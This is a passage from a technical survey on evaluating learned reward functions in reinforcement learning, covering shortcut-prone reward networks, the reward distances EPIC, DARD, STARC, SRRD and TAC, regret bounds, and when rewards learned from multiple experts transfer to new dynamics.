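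To see what the network had learned, the researchers slightly altered each pixel of the images before and after a move and measured how much the network's output changed. Almost all the change came from altering the second image. This was suspicious because the agent hides the block when standing on it, so the second image alone doesn't show where the block was. They guessed that the network was giving 1 whenever the second image contained no goal block and 0 whenever it contained one. Artificial images confirmed the guess. With the block deleted, the network gave nearly 1 although the agent had reached nothing. With two blocks and the agent standing on one, it gave about 0, and with many blocks it gave a large negative number.

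Policies trained on this reward nevertheless did almost exactly as well as policies trained on the true one, even in a new environment with goal blocks in both corners, where the network's outputs were quite different from the true rewards. Reaching a goal was still the best thing to do there, because standing on a block left one block in view and scored about 0, while standing anywhere else left two in view and scored slightly less.

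Michaud and colleagues explain that adding an object that removes all the goal blocks when touched would expose the error. An agent trained on the learned reward would go to that object and earn a true return of 0. Two retraining tests, one of them in a new environment, had succeeded without revealing the error.

They found a similar shortcut in the video game Seaquest, where the reward network relied mostly on the score display. When they hid the display, the network's output became much noisier, but a policy trained on it still scored 540, compared with 712 when the display was visible. Policies trained on the true reward also did worse without the display, falling from 1,746 to 934. The policy trained on the learned reward therefore achieved 58 per cent of the true-reward score without the display, up from 41 per cent with it.

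Examining the network showed what its outputs depended on, but not whether a policy trained on them would succeed. Swapping the values of the best and second-best states may send the agent to the wrong place even though the outputs change only slightly, while rescaling the reward changes every output without doing any harm.

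## Comparing rewards directly, without training a policy

Relearning and reward adaptation both judge a learned reward by a policy trained on it. Gleave and colleagues identify two errors this can cause. A good reward can get a bad score because the training algorithm failed to optimise it, and a wrong reward can get a good score because its mistakes have no effect in the test environment. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and appears to have the right reward. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the outcome the user likes least.

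The alternative is to measure the distance between the learned reward and the true one. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because scaling and shaping can change every value of a reward without changing how it ranks policies. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that two rewards can also be numerically close but rank all policies in opposite orders, as when the same reward is multiplied by 0.001 and by −0.001.

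### How EPIC works

Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which has two stages. The first removes any shaping by putting each reward into a canonical form:

C(r)(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + E[γ r(s', u, y) − r(s, u, y) − γ r(x, u, y)]

Here x and y are states drawn independently at random from a chosen distribution, and u is a randomly drawn action. The formula takes the reward for a move from s to s', adds the discounted average reward for leaving s', and subtracts the average reward for leaving s. If shaping raises the potential of s by 1, the reward for the move and the average that the formula subtracts both fall by 1, so the changes cancel. The last term removes any constant.

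For example, suppose an agent lives in a world of two cells and can choose at each step to be in the left or the right one. It earns 1 for every step that ends in the right cell, and γ is 0.9. A shaped copy of this reward uses a potential of 10 for the right cell and 0 for the left. The two rewards look quite different until they are in canonical form:

| Move | Original reward | Shaped copy | Canonical form of both |
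|---|---|---|---|
| Left to left | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Left to right | 1 | 1 + 9 − 0 = 10 | 0.5 |
| Right to left | 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 | −0.5 |
| Right to right | 1 | 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 | 0.5 |

In the shaped copy, the average reward is 5 for leaving the left cell, −5 for leaving the right cell and 0 overall. The canonical value of moving from left to right is therefore 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0 = 0.5. In the original, all three averages are 0.5, so the canonical value of the same move is 1 + 0.45 − 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.5.

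The second stage calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards and converts it into the Pearson distance:

D = √[(1 − ρ) / 2]

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Scaling a reward doesn't change its correlation with another reward, so it doesn't change the distance. In the two-cell world, the distance between the original reward and its shaped copy is 0, but it would have been 0.38 without the first stage. A reward for ending in the left cell would have a distance of 1 from both.

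The correlation depends on how much weight each move gets. A researcher sets these weights by choosing a coverage distribution, which gives the probability of sampling each move. This distribution often comes from running a policy and recording the moves it makes.

### A bound on regret

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance D between the true reward r and the learned reward limits the regret:

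regret ≤ 16 K ‖r‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

‖r‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward. K describes how well the coverage distribution matches two policies, the best one for the true reward and the best one for the learned reward. At every time step, each policy must be at most K times as likely to make a given move as the coverage distribution is to sample it. If either policy makes a move that the coverage distribution never samples, no K is large enough and the bound doesn't apply.

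The canonical form does not depend on the dynamics, so the bound also holds in untested environments, provided the coverage distribution includes the moves that the policies would make there. A score measured after retraining applies only to the environment where the agent was retrained.

The bound can be very loose. In the two-cell world, with equal weight on all eight combinations of starting cell, action and final cell, K can be as high as 8 and ‖r‖₂ is about 0.7. The bound is then about 900 times the distance. No policy can lose more than 10 in total, so the bound is informative only if the distance is below about 0.01.

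The EPIC distance can reveal a reward error that testing a trained policy would miss. Gleave and colleagues wrote two rewards for a 3-by-3 grid, Path and Cliff, which have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for Cliff takes the top row instead of the middle one, accepting a penalty of 1 to avoid risking a fall with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, even when the coverage distribution includes only moves from the grid without slipping.

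### Do the distances predict returns?

Gleave and colleagues also devised two simpler measures to compare with EPIC. Nearest point in equivalence class (NPEC) searches for the scaled and shaped copy of one reward that lies closest to the other. Episode return correlation (ERC) compares the returns that two rewards give to whole episodes. In a task where a point moves along a line, EPIC gave two equivalent rewards a distance below 0.001, while NPEC gave 0.58 and ERC gave 0.56. NPEC's distance was too high because its search failed to find the closest copy. ERC's was too high because shaping changes each return by the potential of the starting state, and the episodes started in different states.

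The main test used the maze with the movable wall. The table gives each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions, recorded from a policy that moved at random, from an expert, and from a mixture that switched between the two:

| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| Preference learning | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 |
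| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 |
| AIRL, state–action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 |

The distances rank the four learned rewards in the same order as the returns in the original maze, given in the previous section, and both show a large gap between AIRL's two rewards and the other two. With the wall moved, the orders differ because the preference reward trained the best policies, although the regression reward is closer to the true reward. A distance can separate good rewards from bad ones, but it doesn't measure how easy they are to train on.

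The choice of coverage distribution affected EPIC less than the other measures. Under EPIC, AIRL's state-only reward was about 8 times as far from the true reward as the preference reward was with random coverage, and 5 times as far with expert coverage. Under NPEC, the ratio fell from 96 to 2. But EPIC also failed when coverage was bad enough. When Gleave and colleagues confined the samples to a tiny square away from the goal, the regression reward's EPIC distance rose to 0.705, higher than the 0.558 for AIRL's state–action reward.

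The Mirage reward was designed to look accurate on the measures while being wrong. It matches the true reward except near one place on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Random movement rarely gets there and the expert almost never does, so under both distributions Mirage looks better than any of the learned rewards. Policies trained on it scored −30.4 in the original maze and −29.1 with the wall moved, about as badly as those trained on AIRL's state–action reward. Only the mixture of expert and random moves revealed the error, because the expert moves often took the agent round the wall and the random moves then took it away from the goal.

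### Low error with high regret

The Mirage reward is an extreme example of how a reward can be accurate on average and still produce a policy with high regret. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2024) proves that a low enough expected error in a learned reward guarantees low regret, but how low it must be depends on the data distribution. For any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret.

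Suppose one move makes up 1 in 10,000 of the samples, and the learned reward is too high by 10 for that move but correct everywhere else. Its average error is only 0.001, but an agent that can repeat the move will do so at every step and collect the extra 10 each time. EPIC's bound accounts for this through the constant K, which is at least 10,000 here because the agent makes the move 10,000 times as often as the coverage distribution samples it.

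Skalse and colleagues make the same objection to evaluating a reward on held-out data. Optimising the reward changes the agent's behaviour, and a reward that was accurate on the held-out data may be inaccurate in the new situations the agent reaches. Fluri and colleagues show that this problem can persist even when the agent is penalised for moving away from a reference policy, a remedy often used for language models.

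### DARD: avoiding impossible moves

EPIC's canonical form averages over moves between all pairs of states, including pairs that no single step could connect. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward was not trained on such a move, so its value for that move could be anything.

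Their alternative, the dynamics-aware reward distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to choose more realistic moves:

C(r)(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + E[γ r(s', u, y) − r(s, u, x) − γ r(x, u, y)]

Now x is a state the agent could have reached from s, and y is a state it could reach next from s'. The shaping still cancels. The last term can still include impossible moves, because y might not be reachable from x, but x and y are at least close together.

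Wulfe and colleagues tested both measures on Reacher, a simulated arm, with moves sampled from a random policy. They included a "feasibility" reward that equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible moves and returns random noise on impossible ones:

| Reward | EPIC distance | DARD distance | Return after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Feasibility | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
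| Regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Preference learning | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC rates the preference reward as closer to the true reward than the regression reward, although policies trained on the preference reward did much worse. DARD ranks the two correctly, but only by a narrow margin. In a second task, where an agent had to avoid bouncing balls, EPIC gave the regression reward a distance of 0.690 even though policies trained on it performed well. When the researchers also fitted the regression to randomly paired states, the distance fell to 0.014, which confirms that the impossible moves had caused the large distance.

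The improvement depends on the dynamics staying much the same. If the impossible moves might later become possible, EPIC's large distance for the feasibility reward would be a useful warning. In tests where a wall moves or a leg stops working, a DARD distance calculated with the old dynamics could miss errors that matter under the new ones.

AIRL's large EPIC distances in the maze may also come partly from impossible moves. This is hard to check with DARD, which Wulfe and colleagues found works poorly in the maze. Each short step changes the reward very little, so DARD mostly compares noise.

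### STARC: comparing advantages

Skalse and colleagues define a family of distances called STARC (standardised reward comparison), which use the dynamics of the environment where the agent will act. These distances ignore shaping and scaling, as EPIC does, and also S'-redistribution, which leaves each action's average reward unchanged. One way to remove the shaping and redistribution is to pick any fixed policy π, such as one that acts at random, and calculate

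c(r)(s, a) = E[r(s, a, s') + γV^π(s')] − V^π(s)

where s' is drawn from the real dynamics. This is the advantage of action a under policy π. The method then divides the advantages by their overall size, which removes the scale, and measures the distance between the two results. With the ordinary straight-line distance, the largest possible value is 2.

Suppose the outcomes A, B and C from the start of this section are worth 2, 1 and 0 to the user, while the learned reward for them is 2, 0 and 1. An agent that chooses among them at random gets 1 on average under either reward. The advantages are 1, 0 and −1 under the true reward and 1, −1 and 0 under the learned one. After rescaling, the distance between the two sets of advantages is 1, so the error shows up even when the agent can choose A. If A becomes unreachable, the advantages under the two rewards are opposites and the distance is 2.

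A STARC distance applies only to the dynamics used to calculate it. The two rewards for the slippery grid described earlier have a STARC distance of 0 when the grid is slippery and 2, the maximum, when it is not. Someone who wants to know whether a reward will transfer to new dynamics therefore has to calculate the distance with those dynamics. Skalse and Abate used STARC distances in their theorem about small changes in dynamics.

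Skalse and colleagues prove two properties of every STARC distance d. The first, soundness, is an upper bound on regret. Suppose the learned reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁. Then, for some constant U,

J(π₁; P, r) − J(π₂; P, r) ≤ U × (best return − worst return) × d

where both returns in the brackets use the true reward. The inequality covers any pair of policies, so it also applies to training that stops before finding the best one. The second property, completeness, is a matching lower bound: for some constant L above zero, there is always a pair of policies for which the loss is at least L × (best return − worst return) × d. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss.

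EPIC has neither property. Its bound depends on ‖r‖₂, which can be very large even when the best and worst policies have similar returns. For example, a lot of shaping makes the true reward's values large without changing which policy is better. EPIC can also give a positive distance to two rewards that rank policies in the same order under all dynamics.

The researchers compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the corresponding version of STARC. Using EPIC's canonical form with different ways of measuring size and distance reduced the correlation to 0.052.

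In larger environments, sampling noise can make estimated distances very inaccurate. On Reacher, the estimated STARC distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped copy, which should have been 0, and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward, which should have been 2. A random reward scored 1.38. The estimates ranked the three rewards correctly, but STARC's guarantees apply to exact distances.

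### Why no distance gives a lower bound everywhere

Gleave and colleagues observe that no reward distance can bound regret from below in every environment. If the environment moves to a random state at each step, whatever action the agent takes, and the reward depends only on the state, then every policy earns the same expected return. Regret is then zero however different the two rewards being compared are, but a distance that ignores the dynamics would still be positive.

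This is consistent with STARC's lower bound because STARC distances depend on the environment. In the random environment, no action is better than any other under a state-only reward, so every advantage is zero. The distance between any two such rewards is therefore also zero, which agrees with the regret.

The two results also concern different losses. Regret compares the best policies for the two rewards, while STARC's lower bound concerns the worst pair of policies. In the example with three outcomes, the best policy under either reward goes to A while A is available, so the regret is zero even though the STARC distance is 1. The lower bound still holds, because a policy that goes to C scores higher under the learned reward than one that goes to B.

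### SRRD: comparing rewards with missing data

Researchers may have reward values for only a small fraction of moves. A 10-by-10 grid has 10,000 ordered pairs of states, but an agent that can only step to neighbouring cells makes fewer than 400 different moves. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) show in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that these gaps distort the averages in EPIC's canonical form. They repeatedly calculated one canonical value for a reward with eight states and random shaping. The value should have been the same every time, and it was when the sample included every move. Its standard deviation was 2.84 with a third of the moves missing and 7.36 with 77 per cent missing.

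Their sparsity resilient reward distance (SRRD) uses a longer canonical form:

C(r)(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + E[γ r(s', u, S₁) − r(s, u, S₂) − γ r(S₃, u, S₄) + γ² r(S₁, u, S₅) − γ r(S₂, u, S₆) + γ r(S₃, u, S₆) − γ² r(S₄, u, S₅)]

S₁ and S₂ are states that can follow s' and s, respectively. S₃ contains the starting states of all the sampled moves, and S₄ contains the states that follow them. S₅ and S₆ are states that follow S₁ and S₂, respectively. The first three averages resemble EPIC's but leave some shaping behind when the groups of states differ. The other four averages cancel this remaining shaping. All terms except the last two use the kinds of moves the agent makes, so the data are likely to include those moves.

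Nyanhongo and colleagues prove limits on how much shaping can remain because of missing data, relative to the maximum size of the canonical reward. SRRD's limit is half of DARD's and a third of EPIC's. However, the maximum size is proportional to the number of terms in the canonical reward's formula, which is eight for SRRD and four for DARD. The absolute limits for SRRD and DARD are therefore equal, so the main evidence for preferring SRRD is experimental.

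The experiments took separate samples from a reward and a shaped copy of it in a 20-by-20 grid. The correct distance was 0 because the two rewards differed only by shaping. When data were scarce, SRRD gave the distance closest to 0. When the agent could only move to neighbouring cells, EPIC did almost as badly as a comparison method that did not try to remove shaping.

They also used the distances to identify which agent had produced a set of trajectories, by finding the most similar known rewards. Across 28 combinations of task and type of reward, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24. The gains were largest for hand-written rewards, some of which the researchers had deliberately modified with shaping. Recognising an agent from its reward is a different problem from predicting regret, so these results are only indirect evidence that SRRD would predict how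 well a reward transfers.

Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of these comparisons. They object that it requires value functions, which can take about as much computation as the policy training that direct comparison is supposed to avoid. But STARC needs the values of only one fixed policy, and does not have to find the best policy for each reward.

### Ranking whole trajectories

A simpler measure asks only whether two rewards put trajectories in the same order. Muslimani and colleagues introduced the trajectory alignment coefficient (TAC) in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) to check a reward against a person's preferences. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula as

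TAC = (N₊ − N₋) / √[(N₊ + N₋ + T₁)(N₊ + N₋ + T₂)]

N₊ is the number of pairs of trajectories that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and N₋ is the number they rank in opposite orders. T₁ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and T₂ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. A TAC of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means complete disagreement. For the outcomes A, B and C, the learned reward ranks two pairs in the same order as the person and one in the opposite order, so its TAC is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33.

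Researchers also use TAC to compare a learned reward with a known true one. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) used it in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* to test a method in which language models design the features of a reward, and preferences between imagined trajectories set the features' weights. They ranked 500 real trajectories saved while training a policy on the true reward. In an insulin task, a reward learned from a language model's preferences had a TAC of 0.85, compared with 0.27 for a reward that a language model wrote directly from the same description.

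All the trajectories started in the same state, so the starting state's potential cannot affect their order. The final state's potential still can, because these tasks had no discounting. TAC can therefore penalise a reward for harmless shaping.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose TAC because training policies in their environments takes a lot of computation and finding the best ones is impractical. They also wanted to evaluate how a reward ranks all trajectories, not only those at the top. TAC is useful for judging overall agreement, but it can hide the errors that most affect an agent's behaviour. Suppose a learned reward ranks 500 trajectories perfectly, except that it moves the worst one to the top. Only 499 of the 124,750 pairs are in the wrong order, so the TAC is 0.992, yet an agent that chose the highest-ranked trajectory would choose the worst.

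The choice of trajectories matters for the same reason that EPIC's coverage distribution does. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports TAC scores for a new method, R4, on trajectories encountered during training. R4 scored 0.72 on a walking task and 0.63 on a humanoid standing task, the best of five methods on both. On a running task it scored 0.60, against 0.88 for the best method. These scores don't show how the rewards would rank behaviour that never occurred in training.

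### When the true reward is unknown

All these measures need a reference reward to compare the learned reward with. In a benchmark, this can be the true reward, but people usually learn a reward because nobody can write the true one down. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a stand-in on a large set of human data, then using it to evaluate rewards learned from less data. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.10 of the stand-in, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true one. However, establishing how far the stand-in is from the true reward requires at least some access to the true reward.

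TAC can use a person's rankings of trajectories, without a formula for what the person wants. But the person has to compare the trajectories reliably, and the trajectories have to include the behaviour a new policy might produce.

Without a stand-in for the true reward, researchers can still measure the distances between rewards learned by different methods or from different data. Gleave and colleagues argue that a large cluster of similar rewards is more likely to be correct, because several methods have produced nearly the same result. Such agreement is weak evidence if all the methods learned from the same demonstrations, since they may share an error that cannot be detected from those demonstrations.

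## When a learned reward is guaranteed to transfer

Demonstrations of the same task under different dynamics can reveal errors in a learned reward that demonstrations from a single environment would not. Recent work shows how different the environments have to be, how much data the learner needs, and which environments are worth collecting demonstrations in.

### What two environments leave undecided

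Cao and colleagues' formula, given earlier, implies that two rewards that fit the same expert can differ only by

d(s, a) = v(s) − γE[v(s')]

where v is any function of the state and the average follows the dynamics in which the expert acted. A second expert with the same reward but other dynamics allows differences of the same form with a different average. A reward that fits both experts can therefore differ from the true one only by a d that has both forms at once. For every state and action,

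v(s) − γ₁E₁[v(s')] = w(s) − γ₂E₂[w(s')]

Adding a constant to every reward always satisfies this equation. If no other change to the reward does, the two experts determine the reward up to a constant, and the learned reward transfers to any dynamics.

In a world of two cells, button L sends the agent to the left cell and button R to the right one, and γ is 0.9. Setting v to 0 on the left and 10 on the right gives a change to the reward that the first expert's behaviour can't reveal. It adds −9 for pressing R in the left cell, 10 for pressing L in the right cell and 1 for pressing R there. For a second expert, the buttons are swapped, so L leads right and R leads left. Pressing L in the right cell now keeps the agent there, so it could collect the extra 10 at every step. The second expert doesn't behave as if this bonus existed, which rules the change out.

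Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this reasoning into a test. Write T_a for the table of transition probabilities under action a, and I for the identity matrix. For each action, place I − γ₁T_a from the first environment beside I − γ₂T_a from the second, then stack the results for all actions. The experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when

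rank = 2|S| − 1

where |S| is the number of states and the rank counts the independent rows. The matrix has 2|S| columns, and the missing 1 is the constant that no demonstration can reveal. For the two cells, the matrix is:

| Cell, button | v(left) | v(right) | w(left) | w(right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, L | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Left, R | 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Right, L | −0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
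| Right, R | 0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 1 |

The top and bottom rows have the same sum as the middle two, so one row is redundant. The other three are independent, so the rank is 3. This equals 2 × 2 − 1, so the condition holds.

It fails in the earlier two-action example, even if the actions swap effects for the second expert. Both experts leave s₀ immediately, so neither reveals how rewarding it is to be there.

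Often, a task doesn't require identifying the reward fully. Rolland and colleagues prove that a reward fitting two experts works in a third environment if and only if observing an expert there would not further narrow the set of possible rewards. In the two-action example, the reward transfers to any environment where the agent still leaves s₀ immediately and then stays in A or B. It may fail if the agent can remain in s₀.

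A learned reward can also transfer without being identified when part of the state, such as the weather, is outside the agent's control. If the agent can't influence the wind, a bonus for windy days doesn't affect any decision, so no number of experts can rule it out. The bonus is harmless as long as the wind stays independent of the agent. In a 400-state grid with wind, four experts who faced different wind patterns were enough to guarantee transfer to new patterns, although the reward remained unidentified.

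### When the environments are nearly the same

The rank condition either holds or fails, and it assumes that the learner knows each expert's policy exactly. Real learners estimate the policies from a limited number of demonstrations. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this can lead to a badly wrong reward. Their example has an agent that moves between a good state, worth 1 per step, and a bad one, worth 0. In one environment its actions have no effect, and in the other a single action has a tiny effect. The rank condition holds however small that effect is. But the opposite of the true reward explains one expert's behaviour perfectly and the other's almost perfectly, because both act nearly at random. An agent retrained on this reward in an environment where its actions have a larger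 effect will favour the bad state.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different two environments are. Each environment's undetectable changes form a flat surface in the space of all rewards, like a line or plane but usually with more dimensions. Principal angles measure the tilt between two such surfaces. The smallest angle is always zero because both surfaces contain the constant rewards. The next angle, θ₂, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds, and a larger θ₂ means it holds by a wider margin.

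In the two-cell world, the constants account for one direction of each surface, leaving one other to compare. Setting v to 1 on the left and −1 on the right gives the changes (0.1, 1.9, −1.9, −0.1) with normal wiring and (1.9, 0.1, −0.1, −1.9) with crossed wiring, in the order of the table's rows. The angle between these two directions is 84 degrees, close to the maximum of 90. If the second environment had normal wiring but its buttons misfired once in 100 presses, the angle would be 0.6 degrees.

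The result for two experts covers every possible new environment. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, then an agent that retrains on it anywhere loses at most

ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)]

of the true return, with an entropy term included. The constants η and σ depend on the entropy term, the size of the rewards and the environment. Other things being equal, the bound for the misfiring buttons is about 18,000 times weaker than the one for the crossed wires.

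With one expert, the guarantee covers only environments close to the original. The loss is at most

(2/η) · max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max}

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics, and D is the greatest distance between any two rewards that the learner considers possible. More demonstrations reduce ε̂ but leave the other term unchanged.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem that even a tiny change in dynamics can make two equally well-fitting rewards differ as much as possible. The theorem allows rewards that depend on the next state and are arbitrarily large. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour exclude dependence on the next state and limit the size of rewards through D, and their guarantee becomes empty as D grows.

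The guarantees are also too loose to certify a reward in practice. For the usual entropy term, the two-expert bound contains the factor exp[2R/((1 − γ)τ)], where R is the largest reward and τ is the weight on entropy. With R and τ at 1 and γ at 0.9, that factor is nearly 500 million. The angles still correctly predicted how transfer would change in a grid-world experiment where two experts faced wind from different directions. As the wind grew stronger, the angle between the environments widened and the learned reward transferred better, both to a new wind direction and to a windless grid with rearranged actions.

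### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

If some pairs of environments reveal more than others, the learner can try to choose informative ones. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner pick an environment, watch the expert there, update its beliefs about the reward and pick again. It picks the dynamics P that maximise

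min over π of E_r[max over π\* of J(π\*; P, r) − J(π; P, r)]

where the average is over the rewards that the learner still considers plausible. The learner finds the single policy that loses least on average, then asks for a demonstration in the environment where even this compromise loses most. An environment in which no policy can achieve anything scores close to zero.

In one test, the expert walked to the nearest of three goals in a maze while avoiding lava, and the learner could move the obstacles. After two demonstrations in each of three chosen mazes, the learner had found all three goals. A learner that always used the same maze found only the nearest goal, because the expert never went to the others.

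For simulated robots, Kleine Buening and colleagues combined this idea with AIRL. They prepared 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 different ones for testing, with changes to gravity and the robot's body, or to the walls in the case of a maze. Every method received 50 demonstrations. The reward-learning methods then trained a new policy in each test environment, while the imitation methods ran the policy they already had. The table gives average true returns over the test environments, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the expert:

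| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| AIRL, random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| AIRL, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| RIME | −52 | 53 | −11 | −4 |
| GAIL | 17 | 34 | −6 | 110 |
| Behavioural cloning | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Using several environments improved AIRL's rewards on all three robots, but carefully chosen environments were clearly better than random ones only in the maze and on Swimmer, a snake-like robot. Swimmer is also an exception to the usual argument for learning rewards, because its cloned policy scored almost twice as much as the best policy trained on a learned reward and needed no retraining.

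Kleine Buening and colleagues proved no limit on how many demonstrations their method needs. Villin and colleagues supply one, for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Their learner starts by requesting demonstrations in each available environment in turn, until its estimate of the reward is reliable enough to guide its choices. It then selects the dynamics with the largest information gain:

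gain(P) = max over reward directions of (information from P) / (information collected so far)

A "direction" here is a way of changing the feature weights, and P is informative about a direction if a small change in that direction would noticeably alter the expert's behaviour under P. The rule therefore favours environments that are informative about directions the earlier ones gave little information about.

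Villin and colleagues prove that, after the initial phase, the learner's worst loss over the available environments shrinks in proportion to 1/N, ignoring logarithmic factors, where N is the total number of demonstrations it requests. Halving the guaranteed loss takes roughly twice as many demonstrations, compared with four times as many in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's analysis. The rate depends on the number of independent directions the environments can reveal, not on the number of environments. For an environment outside the available set, the bound has an extra term for directions that none of the available environments reveals. Only a better set of environments can reduce this term.

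In the experiments, the learner had ten sets of dynamics to choose from, each with 20 states and five actions, and received 100 demonstrations. The researchers then measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen dynamics. They did this for a "uniform" training set, whose members all differed strongly from one another, and an "arbitrary" one, in which some were similar and others isolated. The losses are multiplied by 100, and lower is better:

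| Method | Uniform set | Arbitrary set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no initial phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice, with initial phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| RIME | 4.91 | 24.47 |

Active choice mattered most in the arbitrary set, where taking turns wastes demonstrations on near-duplicates. The method also worked slightly better without the initial phase that the proof relies on, so the theory doesn't fully explain its success.

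The bottom three rows show that, in both sets, a cloned policy lost less than a policy retrained on a learned reward when the demonstrations came from only one environment. In the uniform set, RIME's single policy lost far less than either. In these results, a reward had an advantage over a policy only when its demonstrations came from varied dynamics.

The largest reduction in demonstrations came in a set of 100 random mazes, where active choice needed 20 demonstrations to match the performance that taking turns reached with 100. The learner often selected mazes in which walls blocked every goal. Villin and colleagues point out that an expert who wanders at random in such a maze shows that all the squares within reach are equally worthless. Kleine Buening and colleagues had dismissed unsolvable mazes as uninformative.

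### Many held-out environments or one altered body

These papers judge a reward by its regret over a collection of environments that supplied no demonstrations. For N test environments, the two summaries are

average regret = (1/N) Σᵢ regret(Pᵢ)

worst-case regret = maxᵢ regret(Pᵢ)

Kleine Buening and colleagues average the true return, which is equivalent to measuring average regret once the scores are on a common scale, while Villin and colleagues report worst-case regret with the entropy term included. A reward with zero regret in nine environments and a regret of 10 in the tenth has an average regret of 1 and a worst-case regret of 10. The average is appropriate if occasional failures are tolerable, and the worst case is appropriate if a single failure could wreck the robot.

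The disabled-ant test corresponds to N = 1. Suppose test environments are drawn at random from the range where the robot will work, and the reward passes in all of them. At the usual 5 per cent level, one pass is still consistent with a true failure rate as high as 95 per cent. Ten passes lower that limit to 26 per cent, and 1,000 lower it to 0.3 per cent. But the ant's designers chose its injury deliberately, so the result doesn't support even this weak statistical claim about other injuries. OPIRL's reward worked far better on one altered ant than on another, so the choice can matter a lot.

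A large collection of test environments has weaknesses too. Its results apply only to the kinds of change it contains, and moderate changes to gravity or limb size may be less demanding than the loss of two legs. A sample of 1,000 environments can also miss a rare one that would give a worse result. Each environment requires a newly trained policy, which takes little compute with 20 states but a lot for a walking robot. Kleine Buening and colleagues used ten test environments for their robots, and Villin and colleagues tested no robots.

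### Does AIRL's own guarantee usually hold?

Fu and colleagues' guarantee for AIRL needs only one environment, but it requires a state-only true reward and decomposable dynamics. Two analyses from 2024 propose replacing decomposability with a rank condition. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduces it, and Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, develop it further. Let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another when the expert chooses the actions. The condition, for a discount factor close to 1, is

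rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

Since the transition probabilities are usually unknown, Zhang and colleagues ask how often the condition would hold if they were random. They treat every possible row of probabilities as equally likely and let the number of states grow. Each row then spreads its probability thinly over all the states, so P has little effect except on constant vectors, and P − I otherwise behaves almost like −I. One of the singular values of P − I, which measure how much it stretches each direction, is exactly 0 and the others cluster around 1, so the rank is almost certainly |S| − 1. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states support this result. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AIRL's framework is sound and that its poor results come from how people train it.

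The conclusion doesn't follow, because the condition does not guarantee that the reward is identifiable. Fu and colleagues' proof relies on comparing the outcomes of different actions in the same state. P averages over the expert's actions, so it loses that comparison. In the earlier example with states x and y, P − I has rank 1, as required, but the actions have no effect, so the expert's behaviour reveals nothing about the reward.

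The condition can also fail when the reward is identifiable. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents a three-state matrix as a case where decomposability holds but AIRL can't recover the reward. From the middle state, the agent has a one-third probability of moving to each outer state or staying put, and it never leaves either outer state. If three different actions produce those three outcomes with certainty, comparing the actions does determine a state-only reward up to a constant.

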